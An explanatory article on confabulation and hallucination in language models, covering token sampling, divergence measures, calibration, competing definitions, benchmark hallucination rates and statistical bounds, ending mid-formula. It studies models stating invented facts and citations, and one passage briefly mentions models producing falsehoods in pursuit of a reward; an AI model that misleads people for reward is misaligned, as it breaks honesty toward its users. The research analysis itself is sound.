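# Confabulation in language models: definitions, measurement against reference distributions, and use as a diagnostic

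## How language models produce text and how distributions are compared

In artificial intelligence research, confabulation is fluent content that a language model states without hedging but that its input and knowledge do not support. Hallucination is the broader and more common term, and researchers disagree about how to define both. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a typical case in which OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, also all wrong.

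A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Researchers can measure these probabilities, which help explain where the false titles come from.

### From a prompt to a sentence

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary: the next-token distribution. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps, so for three tokens:

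P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

Nearly all language models are Transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this design and next-token training have changed little across most major models. At each position in the text, the network holds a list of numbers, called the activation, which every layer revises. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers for the smallest version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and 126 layers and 16,384 numbers for the largest. A prompt of a hundred tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations in the smallest version, one for each layer at each position.

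After the last layer the model compares the activation at the final position with a stored vector for each token. The result is a raw score z for each token, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u) / T)

T is the temperature, which the user or developer chooses. Suppose a model is asked "In which year did the Titanic sink?", each year is one token, and the only possible answers are 1912 (the correct one), 1913 and 1922. Logits of 0.69, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of 1912 to 0.67, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to 0.41. The ranking stays the same at every temperature, and no answer's probability reaches zero.

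Every step before the draw is deterministic. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as a token's probability. In the Titanic example, the same model and prompt produce a wrong year half the time. Greedy decoding removes chance by always choosing the most probable token. Top-p sampling is a compromise between the two. As *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes it, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

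Trimming is meant to keep implausible tokens out of the text. If such tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, Aboulalaâ calculates that the software is almost certain to draw at least one over 500 tokens. The model then continues from that token as it would from any other text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature of their programming interfaces to 1.0, and several frontier models now reject any other sampling setting. This limits anyone who wants to study a model by drawing many answers under different settings.

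### Why fluency and truth come apart

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, adjusting its billions of parameters so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and responses. This is also next-token training, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out, though developers usually count the penalty only on the response. Reinforcement learning then shifts probability toward responses that receive a high reward, which is often a score fitted to human preferences.

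The software never checks a fact when choosing a token. A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the training text, and Aboulalaâ stresses that no term in the pretraining objective refers to the world. OpenAI notes that the training text also has no labels for true and false. If that text had misdated the sinking to 1913 often enough, a model that fitted it better would give 1913 more probability and have a lower training penalty.

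Predicting text well takes a great deal of factual knowledge, so correct answers are not accidental. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes pretraining as building a statistical representation of the world, which inherits the uneven frequency of facts in the corpus. A search tool can also help by adding the right year to the prompt. But the model writes "1912" by the same process as "1922", and both read equally fluently.

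### Measuring how far apart two distributions lie

Researchers decide whether a model's output is abnormal by comparing it with a reference distribution, which they can choose in several ways. Suppose 100 people answer the Titanic question, and 75 say 1912, 24 say 1913 and one says 1922. For these three years, in that order, the reference distribution Q is (0.75, 0.24, 0.01), and the model's distribution P is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

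**Entropy** needs only one distribution. It measures how uncertain the outcome of a draw is.

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The model's entropy is 1.5 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three answers, and the reference distribution's is 0.87. A model that answered 1922 every time would have an entropy of zero whether or not 1922 was correct, so low entropy does not show that an answer is right.

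**Kullback–Leibler divergence** (KL) measures the average extra surprise, in bits, for an observer who expects Q and receives answers drawn from P.

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The three answers contribute −0.29, 0.01 and 1.16, which total 0.88 bits. The largest contribution comes from 1922, to which the model gives 25 times the reference's probability. Exchanging the two distributions changes the contributions to 0.44, −0.01 and −0.05, which total 0.38. Each term is then weighted by the reference's probability, which is very low for 1922, so the model's excess probability on that answer has little effect on the total.

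Suppose the one respondent in a hundred who answered 1922 switches to 1913. The reference becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0), the last term divides by zero, and KL(P ‖ Q) rises from 0.88 bits to infinity. (Some papers, including *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017), call it undefined.) Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so this does not happen with two untrimmed model distributions. It can easily happen when the reference is built from a finite count of answers or has been trimmed by top-p sampling. The usual fix is to give every answer a little probability, but the result depends on how much. If 1922 gets a probability of 0.001, taken from 1913, the divergence is 1.70 bits, about twice its value at 0.01.

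**Jensen–Shannon divergence** (JS) measures how far the two distributions lie, on average, from an even mixture of both.

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Here the mixture M is (0.625, 0.245, 0.13) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.12 bits. Swapping P and Q does not change the result. The divergence is always finite because M gives some probability to every answer that P or Q does. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) gives its upper bound as log 2, or one bit, even for distributions that share no answers.

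**Total variation distance** (TV) measures the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of answers.

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the example this is 0.25, the gap on 1912.

**Wasserstein distance** is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

W(P, Q) = minimum over γ of Σ γ(x, y) d(x, y)

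The plan γ lists how much probability moves from answer x to answer y, and d is the distance between those answers. Measured in years, the best plan moves 0.24 of the probability from 1922 to 1912 and 0.01 from 1913 to 1912, for a total of 2.41 years. If the model's third answer had been 1914, the Wasserstein distance would drop to 0.49 years, while every other number in this example would stay the same. Only Wasserstein distance is smaller when a wrong answer is closer to the right one. However, it requires a distance between answers, and dissertation titles have no obvious one. *Testing Distributions of Huge Objects* (2022) proves that Wasserstein distance equals total variation when all different answers are at distance 1 from each other.

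| Measure | One person answers 1922 | Nobody answers 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P ‖ Q) | 0.88 bits | infinite |
| KL(Q ‖ P) | 0.38 bits | 0.44 bits |
| JS | 0.12 bits | 0.14 bits |
| TV | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein | 2.41 years | 2.50 years |

None of these measures is correct in general. In *VERaiPHY*, a statistical guide for physicists, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) recommend KL-type divergences when the probabilities themselves are available, total variation as a strict test of whether two distributions can be told apart, and Wasserstein distance when closeness between outcomes matters. Some of their values are related. For example, with base-2 logarithms, JS never exceeds TV, according to *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (2022).

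The divergence also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Merging 1913 and 1922 into a single category, "wrong year", lowers KL(P ‖ Q) from 0.88 to 0.21 bits, although neither the model nor the hundred people have changed. Merging categories can never raise KL or JS, so a low divergence may reflect coarse categories more than close agreement.

Post-training itself uses a divergence from a reference. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers look for the model π that maximizes

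E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for response y, π₀ is a reference model, usually the one from before this stage, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The solution multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. In the Titanic example, a reward that triples the weight of 1912 moves the model from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). If raters had preferred 1922 instead, the same formula would have given that year a probability of one half. The reward favors truth only as far as the people or programs that assign it can recognize it.

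### Calibration and AUROC

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual measure, expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, calculates the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.1.

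A model's confidence can mean the probability of its tokens, a percentage it writes out, or the hedging in its wording, and a model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. Aboulalaâ adds that pretraining pushes token probabilities toward the frequencies of text, and that matching those frequencies entails nothing about whether an assertion is true. This is logically correct, but models have measured better than it might suggest. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined calibration on the meaning of whole answers and found that nearly all base models (those with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems, even in base models.

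There is little public information about the calibration of the post-trained models that people use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. The report on the older GPT-4 did include such results and documented that reinforcement learning from human feedback had affected the model's calibration.

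Detectors of invented content need a different yardstick. A detector attaches a score to each output, and its AUROC is the chance that a random invented output scores higher than a random sound one:

AUROC = Pr(score of invented output > score of sound output)

If two invented outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair an invented output with a sound one. The invented output scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of inventions caught against the share of sound outputs flagged by mistake as the threshold changes. Papers often report differences in AUROC in points, or hundredths. For example, Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025) tested a detector for models that process images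 and text in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*. Their detector uses the logits of the first ten tokens and beat one that uses only the first token by 9.4 points on average.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5 because it would be the same for errors and correct answers. AUROC also does not depend on how rare inventions are. Suppose that, at some threshold, a detector catches 90% of inventions and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs. If one output in a hundred is an invention, only about one flag in twelve will be correct.

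## What counts as confabulation and how the definition sets the rate

Researchers have to decide which outputs count as confabulations before they can compute a detector's AUROC. They use different rules, and switching rules can change a model's published confabulation rate by tens of percentage points even when its answers stay the same.

### From the clinic to language models

In the late 1880s the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients with severe memory loss, many of them heavy drinkers, who recounted events that had never happened. A patient who had spent weeks in bed might tell visitors he had gone out the day before. Korsakoff called these accounts pseudo-reminiscences, and "confabulation" became the usual term in the early twentieth century. The patients believed what they said, often despite plain evidence against it, and did not intend to deceive.

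The psychiatrist Berlyne, in *Confabulation* (1972), defined confabulation as a falsified memory in a fully conscious person whose amnesia has an organic cause. Clinicians still cite this definition, which excludes delirium by requiring full consciousness, and excludes ordinary forgetting and tall stories by requiring an organic cause.

Kopelman's *Two types of confabulation* (1987) distinguishes provoked from spontaneous confabulation. Provoked confabulations are wrong answers that patients give when someone tests their memory, while spontaneous ones come without any question, and some patients act on them. Kopelman asked healthy people and patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease to recall a short story, and found that healthy people who recalled it after a long delay made errors much like the patients' errors. Kopelman therefore took provoked confabulation to be a normal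 response to a weak memory, and suggested that spontaneous confabulation also requires damage to the frontal lobes.

Berlyne's conditions do not apply to language models, which have no brain or personal past. Models do show the same pattern of behavior, in which fluent material fills a gap in memory and the wording gives no sign of the gap. Provoked confabulation is the closer match because a chatbot's inventions nearly always respond to a prompt and do not require a malfunction.

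*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, turns Kopelman's description into three measurements:

- The entropy of the model's next-token distributions stands in for confident delivery.
- An "elaboration ratio" stands in for the story that a patient builds around a false memory.
- The gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual confidence stands in for failed self-monitoring.

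These measurements contribute to a profile of six categories, including spontaneous and provoked confabulation. The automatic labels agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 50 outputs with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers applied the profile to 200 outputs from a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They compared the model's behavior with and without written reasoning before the answer. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). With reasoning off, it declined to answer 69% of the questions. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without.

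The clinical labels fit this experiment loosely. Every output answered a question, so by Kopelman's criterion every confabulation was provoked. The paper instead uses "spontaneous" for answers that are confident, elaborate and coherent. That distinction is useful to a reader who has to spot errors, but it doesn't show whether two different mechanisms are at work, which was Kopelman's point. The model also had only 1.5 billion parameters and 17% accuracy, so the results are weak evidence about the large models most people use.

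"Hallucination" came into artificial intelligence through computer vision, where it first referred to something desirable. In *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), Baker and Kanade enlarged small, blurred photographs of faces by adding plausible detail that the original pixels did not contain. By 2018 the word was being used for errors. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach and colleagues counted objects that a caption mentioned but the image did not contain. They reported both the share of mentioned objects that were absent and the share of captions with at least one absent object. These rates can differ widely. If ten captions mention five objects each, and five of the captions include one absent object each, the rate is 10% by object and 50% by caption. Machine translation researchers adopted the word at about the same time for translations that were disconnected from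 the source sentence.

### What each definition compares the output with

In translation and summarization, evaluators can compare the output with a source text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) compared one-sentence summaries with the news articles they summarized. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the article, and an extrinsic one adds information that the article does not contain. More than 70% of the summaries had at least one hallucination, and most hallucinations were extrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination can be true, because a model may add a correct fact from its training, but over 90% were wrong. The comparison misses errors that a summary repeats from the article, because the summary is still faithful to it.

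People who ask a chatbot a factual question usually supply no source, so evaluators check the answer against real-world facts. NIST, the US standards institute, mainly takes this approach in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. It prefers the word "confabulation" and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The category also includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's own earlier statements in the same context. NIST notes an objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software, but "confabulation" is a term from psychiatry and is open to the same objection.

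Checking a model's answers against the world treats outdated answers and inventions alike. Suppose a model's training data ends in June and a country elects a new president in July. If the model names the old president in August, the answer is false, but the model has invented nothing. *HalluLens* (Bang et al., 2025) therefore separates hallucination from factuality. It calls a hallucination extrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the prompt. Maynez and colleagues use "extrinsic" differently, without reference to the training data. Developers seldom publish their training data, so evaluators have to rely on texts that nearly every model has trained on, such as Wikipedia.

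*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) uses "confabulation" for a narrower class of errors: claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software draws. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned a common misconception, falsehoods in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. The exclusion makes the class measurable, because a researcher can detect arbitrariness by comparing the model's answers with one another.

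In a 2026 proposal, Kim and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite way, for errors that no equivalent rewording of the question corrects. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times who wrote an obscure novel, with different seeds and equivalent wordings. If the model gives the right name four times and six different wrong names, the errors are confabulations for Farquhar and colleagues, but not for Kim and colleagues, because asking again can recover the right name. If the model gives the same wrong name all ten times, the error is a confabulation for Kim and colleagues but not for Farquhar and colleagues. An error meets both definitions only when the answers vary and the right one never appears. A detector that performs well on confabulations under one definition may therefore miss most of those under the other.

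In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation" in favor of "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for the truth. They argue that "hallucination" suggests a chatbot misperceives a world it is trying to describe, and that "confabulation" suggests something exceptional happens when the output is false. The model predicts tokens in the same way whether the output is true or false, and they count correct answers as bullshit too.

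Those who apply one term to every output are right that the same process produces true and false answers, as the dart throw in the Titanic example shows. But a term that applies to every output cannot be used to measure a rate. True and false answers can also look different from the outside even when the same process produces them, and the good calibration of most base models suggests that they often do.

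### One invented citation under every definition

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a newspaper article about tired hospital staff and asks it to summarize the article and cite one supporting study. The chatbot ends its summary by citing "Marlow and Quist (2014), *Night Shifts and Recall in Nurses*" without any warning. Neither the researchers nor the study exists.

| Definition | Comparison | Verdict | What would change it |
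|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition of confabulation | Input and model's knowledge | Confabulation | A warning that the reference may be wrong |
| Maynez and colleagues | The article | Extrinsic hallucination | The article contains the same false reference |
| NIST | The world | Confabulation | Such a study happens to exist |
| Bang and colleagues | The training data | Extrinsic hallucination | A training document cites the same false study |
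| Farquhar and colleagues | The model's other answers | Confabulation if the study changes with the seed | The same study appears every time |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers to reworded questions | Confabulation if no wording produces a real study | One wording does |
| *The Character of Confabulation* | Confidence, elaboration and self-monitoring | Spontaneous if confident and elaborate, provoked if brief | A refusal to name a study |
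| Hicks and colleagues | None | Bullshit | Nothing |

The entry for training data is more plausible than it looks. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) found large numbers of false references in an audit of scientific papers from four large repositories. A future model could learn of the Marlow and Quist study from one of those papers and repeat it faithfully, giving an answer that agrees with its training data but is false.

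The table also treats every citation as either real or invented, although many are partly wrong. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, 2024) gave three early chatbots the inclusion criteria of published medical reviews and asked for matching papers. It counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By this rule, GPT-4 hallucinated 34 of 119 references (29%), GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40%, and Google's Bard 91%. Only 16 of GPT-4's references were among those the human reviewers had used, so another 69 were not hallucinated by this rule but did not match the reviews. An evaluator who took the reviewers' list as the standard would report an error rate of 87% for GPT-4.

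Stricter rules about details also raise the rate. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and looked for every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the citations were to works that did not exist, and 43% of the citations to real works had substantive errors. If citations with those errors also count as confabulations, the rate rises from 55% to 74%.

Even with a fixed rule, the rate depends on who or what applies it. Evaluators often use a language model to check citations, and *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how reliable these checkers are. Those whose training data ended by mid-2025 wrongly flagged far more genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 than from 2021 to 2023. They also caught more of the false citations, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Two models with later training data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, did not show this rise in false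 alarms. The older checkers were in effect testing whether a citation matched their training data, when the evaluator wanted to know whether it was real. If a list of 100 recent references contains two false ones, and a checker catches both but also flags 30% of the real ones, the evaluator would report a hallucination rate of 31% instead of 2%.

### How the denominator sets the rate

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 24 wrongly, and declines the other 16. With C for correct, W for wrong and D for declined, there are three common ways to turn these counts into a rate:

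- Share of all questions: W / (C + W + D) = 24 / 100 = 24%
- Share of attempts: W / (C + W) = 24 / 84 = 29%
- Share of questions not answered correctly: W / (W + D) = 24 / 40 = 60%

The share of all questions answered wrongly predicts how often a user will get a wrong answer. The share of attempted answers that are wrong estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong once the user has received it. The share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, separately from how much it knows.

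What counts as an invention also changes the numerator. If the model hedged six of its 24 wrong answers, and 14 of the 24 changed when a researcher asked again, the same 100 responses would give nine possible rates, from 14% to 60%.

| Errors counted | Of 100 questions | Of 84 attempts | Of 40 not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 wrong answers | 24% | 29% | 60% |
| 18 wrong answers without hedging | 18% | 21% | 45% |
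| 14 wrong answers that vary | 14% | 17% | 35% |

The choice can also reverse the ranking of two models. A stronger model might answer 90 of the 100 questions correctly and 8 wrongly, and decline 2. It gives a third as many wrong answers as the weaker model, and its error rate is 8% whether measured over all questions or only those it attempts. But of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it answers 80% wrongly rather than declining, compared with 60% for the weaker model. A model that never declines scores 100% on this measure even if it makes only one mistake in a thousand questions.

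In the experiment in *The Character of Confabulation*, whether reasoning raised or lowered the error rate depends on whether the rate is calculated per attempt or per question. With reasoning off, the model declined 69% of the questions and answered 3% correctly. If the remaining 28% were all wrong answers, 90% of its attempts were wrong. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and got 83% wrong. Under that assumption, reasoning slightly lowered the error rate per attempt but roughly tripled the share of questions answered wrongly.

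### AA-Omniscience and HalluHard

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, defines the "hallucination rate" in its AA-Omniscience benchmark as the share of questions not answered correctly. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version as 3,000 private questions with open answers. Models answer without tools such as web search.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at high reasoning effort) shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. If neither model gave partly correct answers, Grok 4 was wrong on 39% of all questions and 50% of those it attempted, while GPT-5 was wrong on 49% and 56%. The gap between the two models is therefore 17 points on the company's hallucination measure, 10 points over all questions and 6 points over attempts.

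Hallucination rates still differ greatly among more recent models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November, had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience. In late October, Artificial Analysis had measured a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, both at high effort.

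Astra's rate of 59% is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, not of all questions. At an accuracy of 60%, for example, it would answer about 24% of all questions wrongly. Still, greater knowledge can hardly make up for a difference as large as the one between Astra and Argon. A model with 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4% answers 2% of all questions wrongly. A model with a rate of 59% would need an accuracy of nearly 97% to match that.

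Comparisons with earlier results need some care because, for version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. Removing easy questions affects the three rates differently. If an evaluator dropped 30 of the 60 questions answered correctly in the example because they were too easy, the share of all questions would rise from 24% to 34%, and the share of attempts from 29% to 44%. The company's measure would stay at 60% because it ignores correct answers, although new and corrected questions can change it.

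The company's overall Intelligence Index weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. In the example, these contribute 6 and 2 points, for a total of 8. If the model guessed on the 16 questions it had declined and got four right, its accuracy would rise to 64% and its hallucination rate to 100%. The total would fall to 6.4 points, although a ranking by accuracy alone would favor guessing.

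*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, applies a stricter standard by requiring the model to cite sources that support its factual claims. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and continues each as a conversation, in which an early error can lead to later ones. An automated judge searches the web, opens the cited source and checks whether it supports the claim, so a genuine reference counts as a failure if it does not contain what the model attributes to it. In the results published in February, the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, so the figure is better evidence about the kind of error that remains with web search than about current rates.

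### Why invented references have become rare while these rates stay high

In November 2026, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) reported an apparently contrary result in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was Walters and Wilder's 55% rate of invented citations. With the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, describes the current frontier as "at or approaching zero".

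Queen and Zou class a finding as expired when a fifth or less of the original effect remains on the trend line fitted across models. Invented citations are among the 22 findings they class as expired. A rate that was originally 55% would qualify after falling to 11%, so the label alone does not establish that the problem has gone. The direct tests of recent models are stronger evidence.

This is compatible with a hallucination rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience, partly because the two rates have different denominators. Walters and Wilder divided invented citations by all citations, so every correct citation lowers their rate. The company leaves correct answers out of its denominator. If a model produced 1,000 citations, five of them invented, and never declined to give one, its rate would be 0.5% by Walters and Wilder's method and 100% by the company's.

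The tasks also differ. A model writing a literature review can choose to cite well-known works, but a model answering a quiz question must give one particular fact or decline. Artificial Analysis also removes questions once they become too easy, which keeps the test near the limit of what models know. Queen and Zou's other results fit this explanation. They class hallucinations in niche domains and invented software package names as weakened, meaning the effects are smaller than in the original papers but have not expired.

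*HalluHard* also differs in that its judge checks whether a source supports the claim. A model can stop inventing references and still attach real ones to claims they do not support, and a reader who checks only that a cited paper exists would miss such errors. Fan and colleagues found that these errors remained common even with web search.

Published results also often describe old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the study appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications evaluated models at least a year old. Queen and Zou found that most of the claims they tested had disappeared or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. A hallucination rate in a recent journal may therefore describe a model that few people still use, so a reader needs the model's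 name and release date as much as the percentage.

Even a low rate can produce many false references across a large body of text. Yin audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. That is about 0.13% of all the references audited, but a larger share of those from 2025, because the audit also covered other years. The number depends on which models authors had used by then and what they checked before submitting, so it is not any model's error rate. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of the false references.

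## Why a model that matches its training text still invents facts

Pretraining brings a model's distribution as close as possible to that of its training text. Training only on true text does not ensure that the model writes only true statements, because of how training measures closeness. The average training penalty equals the entropy of the text plus KL(text ‖ model), and the entropy is fixed, so lowering the penalty means lowering the divergence. A falsehood that never occurs in the text has probability zero there, so its own term in the divergence is zero no matter how much probability the model gives it. Giving it probability raises the penalty only by taking probability from true statements.

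Suppose every training document is true, and a model gives 80% of its probability to true documents, in the right proportions, and 20% to false ones. The divergence is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits per document. For documents of 100 tokens, that is about 0.003 bits per token. If the model gave zero probability to one of the true documents, the divergence would be infinite. Leaving out a true document therefore raises the divergence far more than adding false ones, so a model does best by keeping some probability on statements that were not in its training data.

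### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how much of that probability must go to falsehoods. They studied arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. A model that has learned arithmetic can work out that 17 is less than 124,398 without having read it, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Their assumptions favor the model: the documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, each contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and there is no misleading prompt.

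Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new:

statements that appear exactly once / all statements = 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%

This estimate works because a statement picked at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next one. The person it describes is missing from the other 9,999 exactly when it is one of the 2,000 statements about people who appear only once, and the chance of that is 20%. The estimate divides by the number of statements rather than the number of people, so it would still be 20% if the other 8,000 statements covered 500 famous people, even though 80% of the people would then appear only once.

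Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to claims instead of tokens. A model is calibrated if, among the claims it generates with a given probability, the average probability in real text is the same. Such a model must assign at least about 20% of its probability to birthdays that are not in its training text, because that is how often they appear. But nothing in the training text indicates which of 365 dates is right for a person it never mentions. Only 1/365 of that probability therefore falls on true dates, and the rest, about 19.9% of the model's output, is false.

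The predicted errors concern people who never appeared in the training text. A model with a perfect memory could recite all 2,000 single facts, since they were in that text. Their number indicates how much the text leaves out. The 20% is an average that weights each birthday by how often the source mentions it, so the same model might make no mistakes about famous people and be wrong nearly every time about people missing from the text.

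An estimate from a finite sample can be off, so the proven bound subtracts several terms. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets, Kalai and Vempala's simplest version gives

false output ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term alone is 0.82, so this version guarantees nothing. It works better for facts with a vast number of false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

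In the 2025 paper behind the dissertation example, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved a sharper version that also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid answer:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guarantee depends heavily on N.

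| Birthday statements | Appearing once | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | none |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 18.0% |

With 10,000 statements, 20% is a reasonable estimate of the minimum error rate but not a guarantee. The paper also proves that the minimum cannot be much higher in general. With 100 million statements, some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most 20.1%.

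The theory predicts different error rates for different kinds of fact. Country capitals appear often in training text, so the bound is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also appear repeatedly, on personal web pages, in publication indexes and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical reason for models to invent references, and suspected that the cause was a limit on how much a network can store. The bound does not explain invented citations, the best-known kind of confabulation, but it is compatible with their recent sharp decline.

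### From writing a statement to judging one

The same 2025 paper from OpenAI places missing facts within a more general argument, which relates writing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take this test: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and invalid otherwise. The two error rates then satisfy

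err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood.
- err_judge is the share of test items that it labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones.
- δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives to the same statements.

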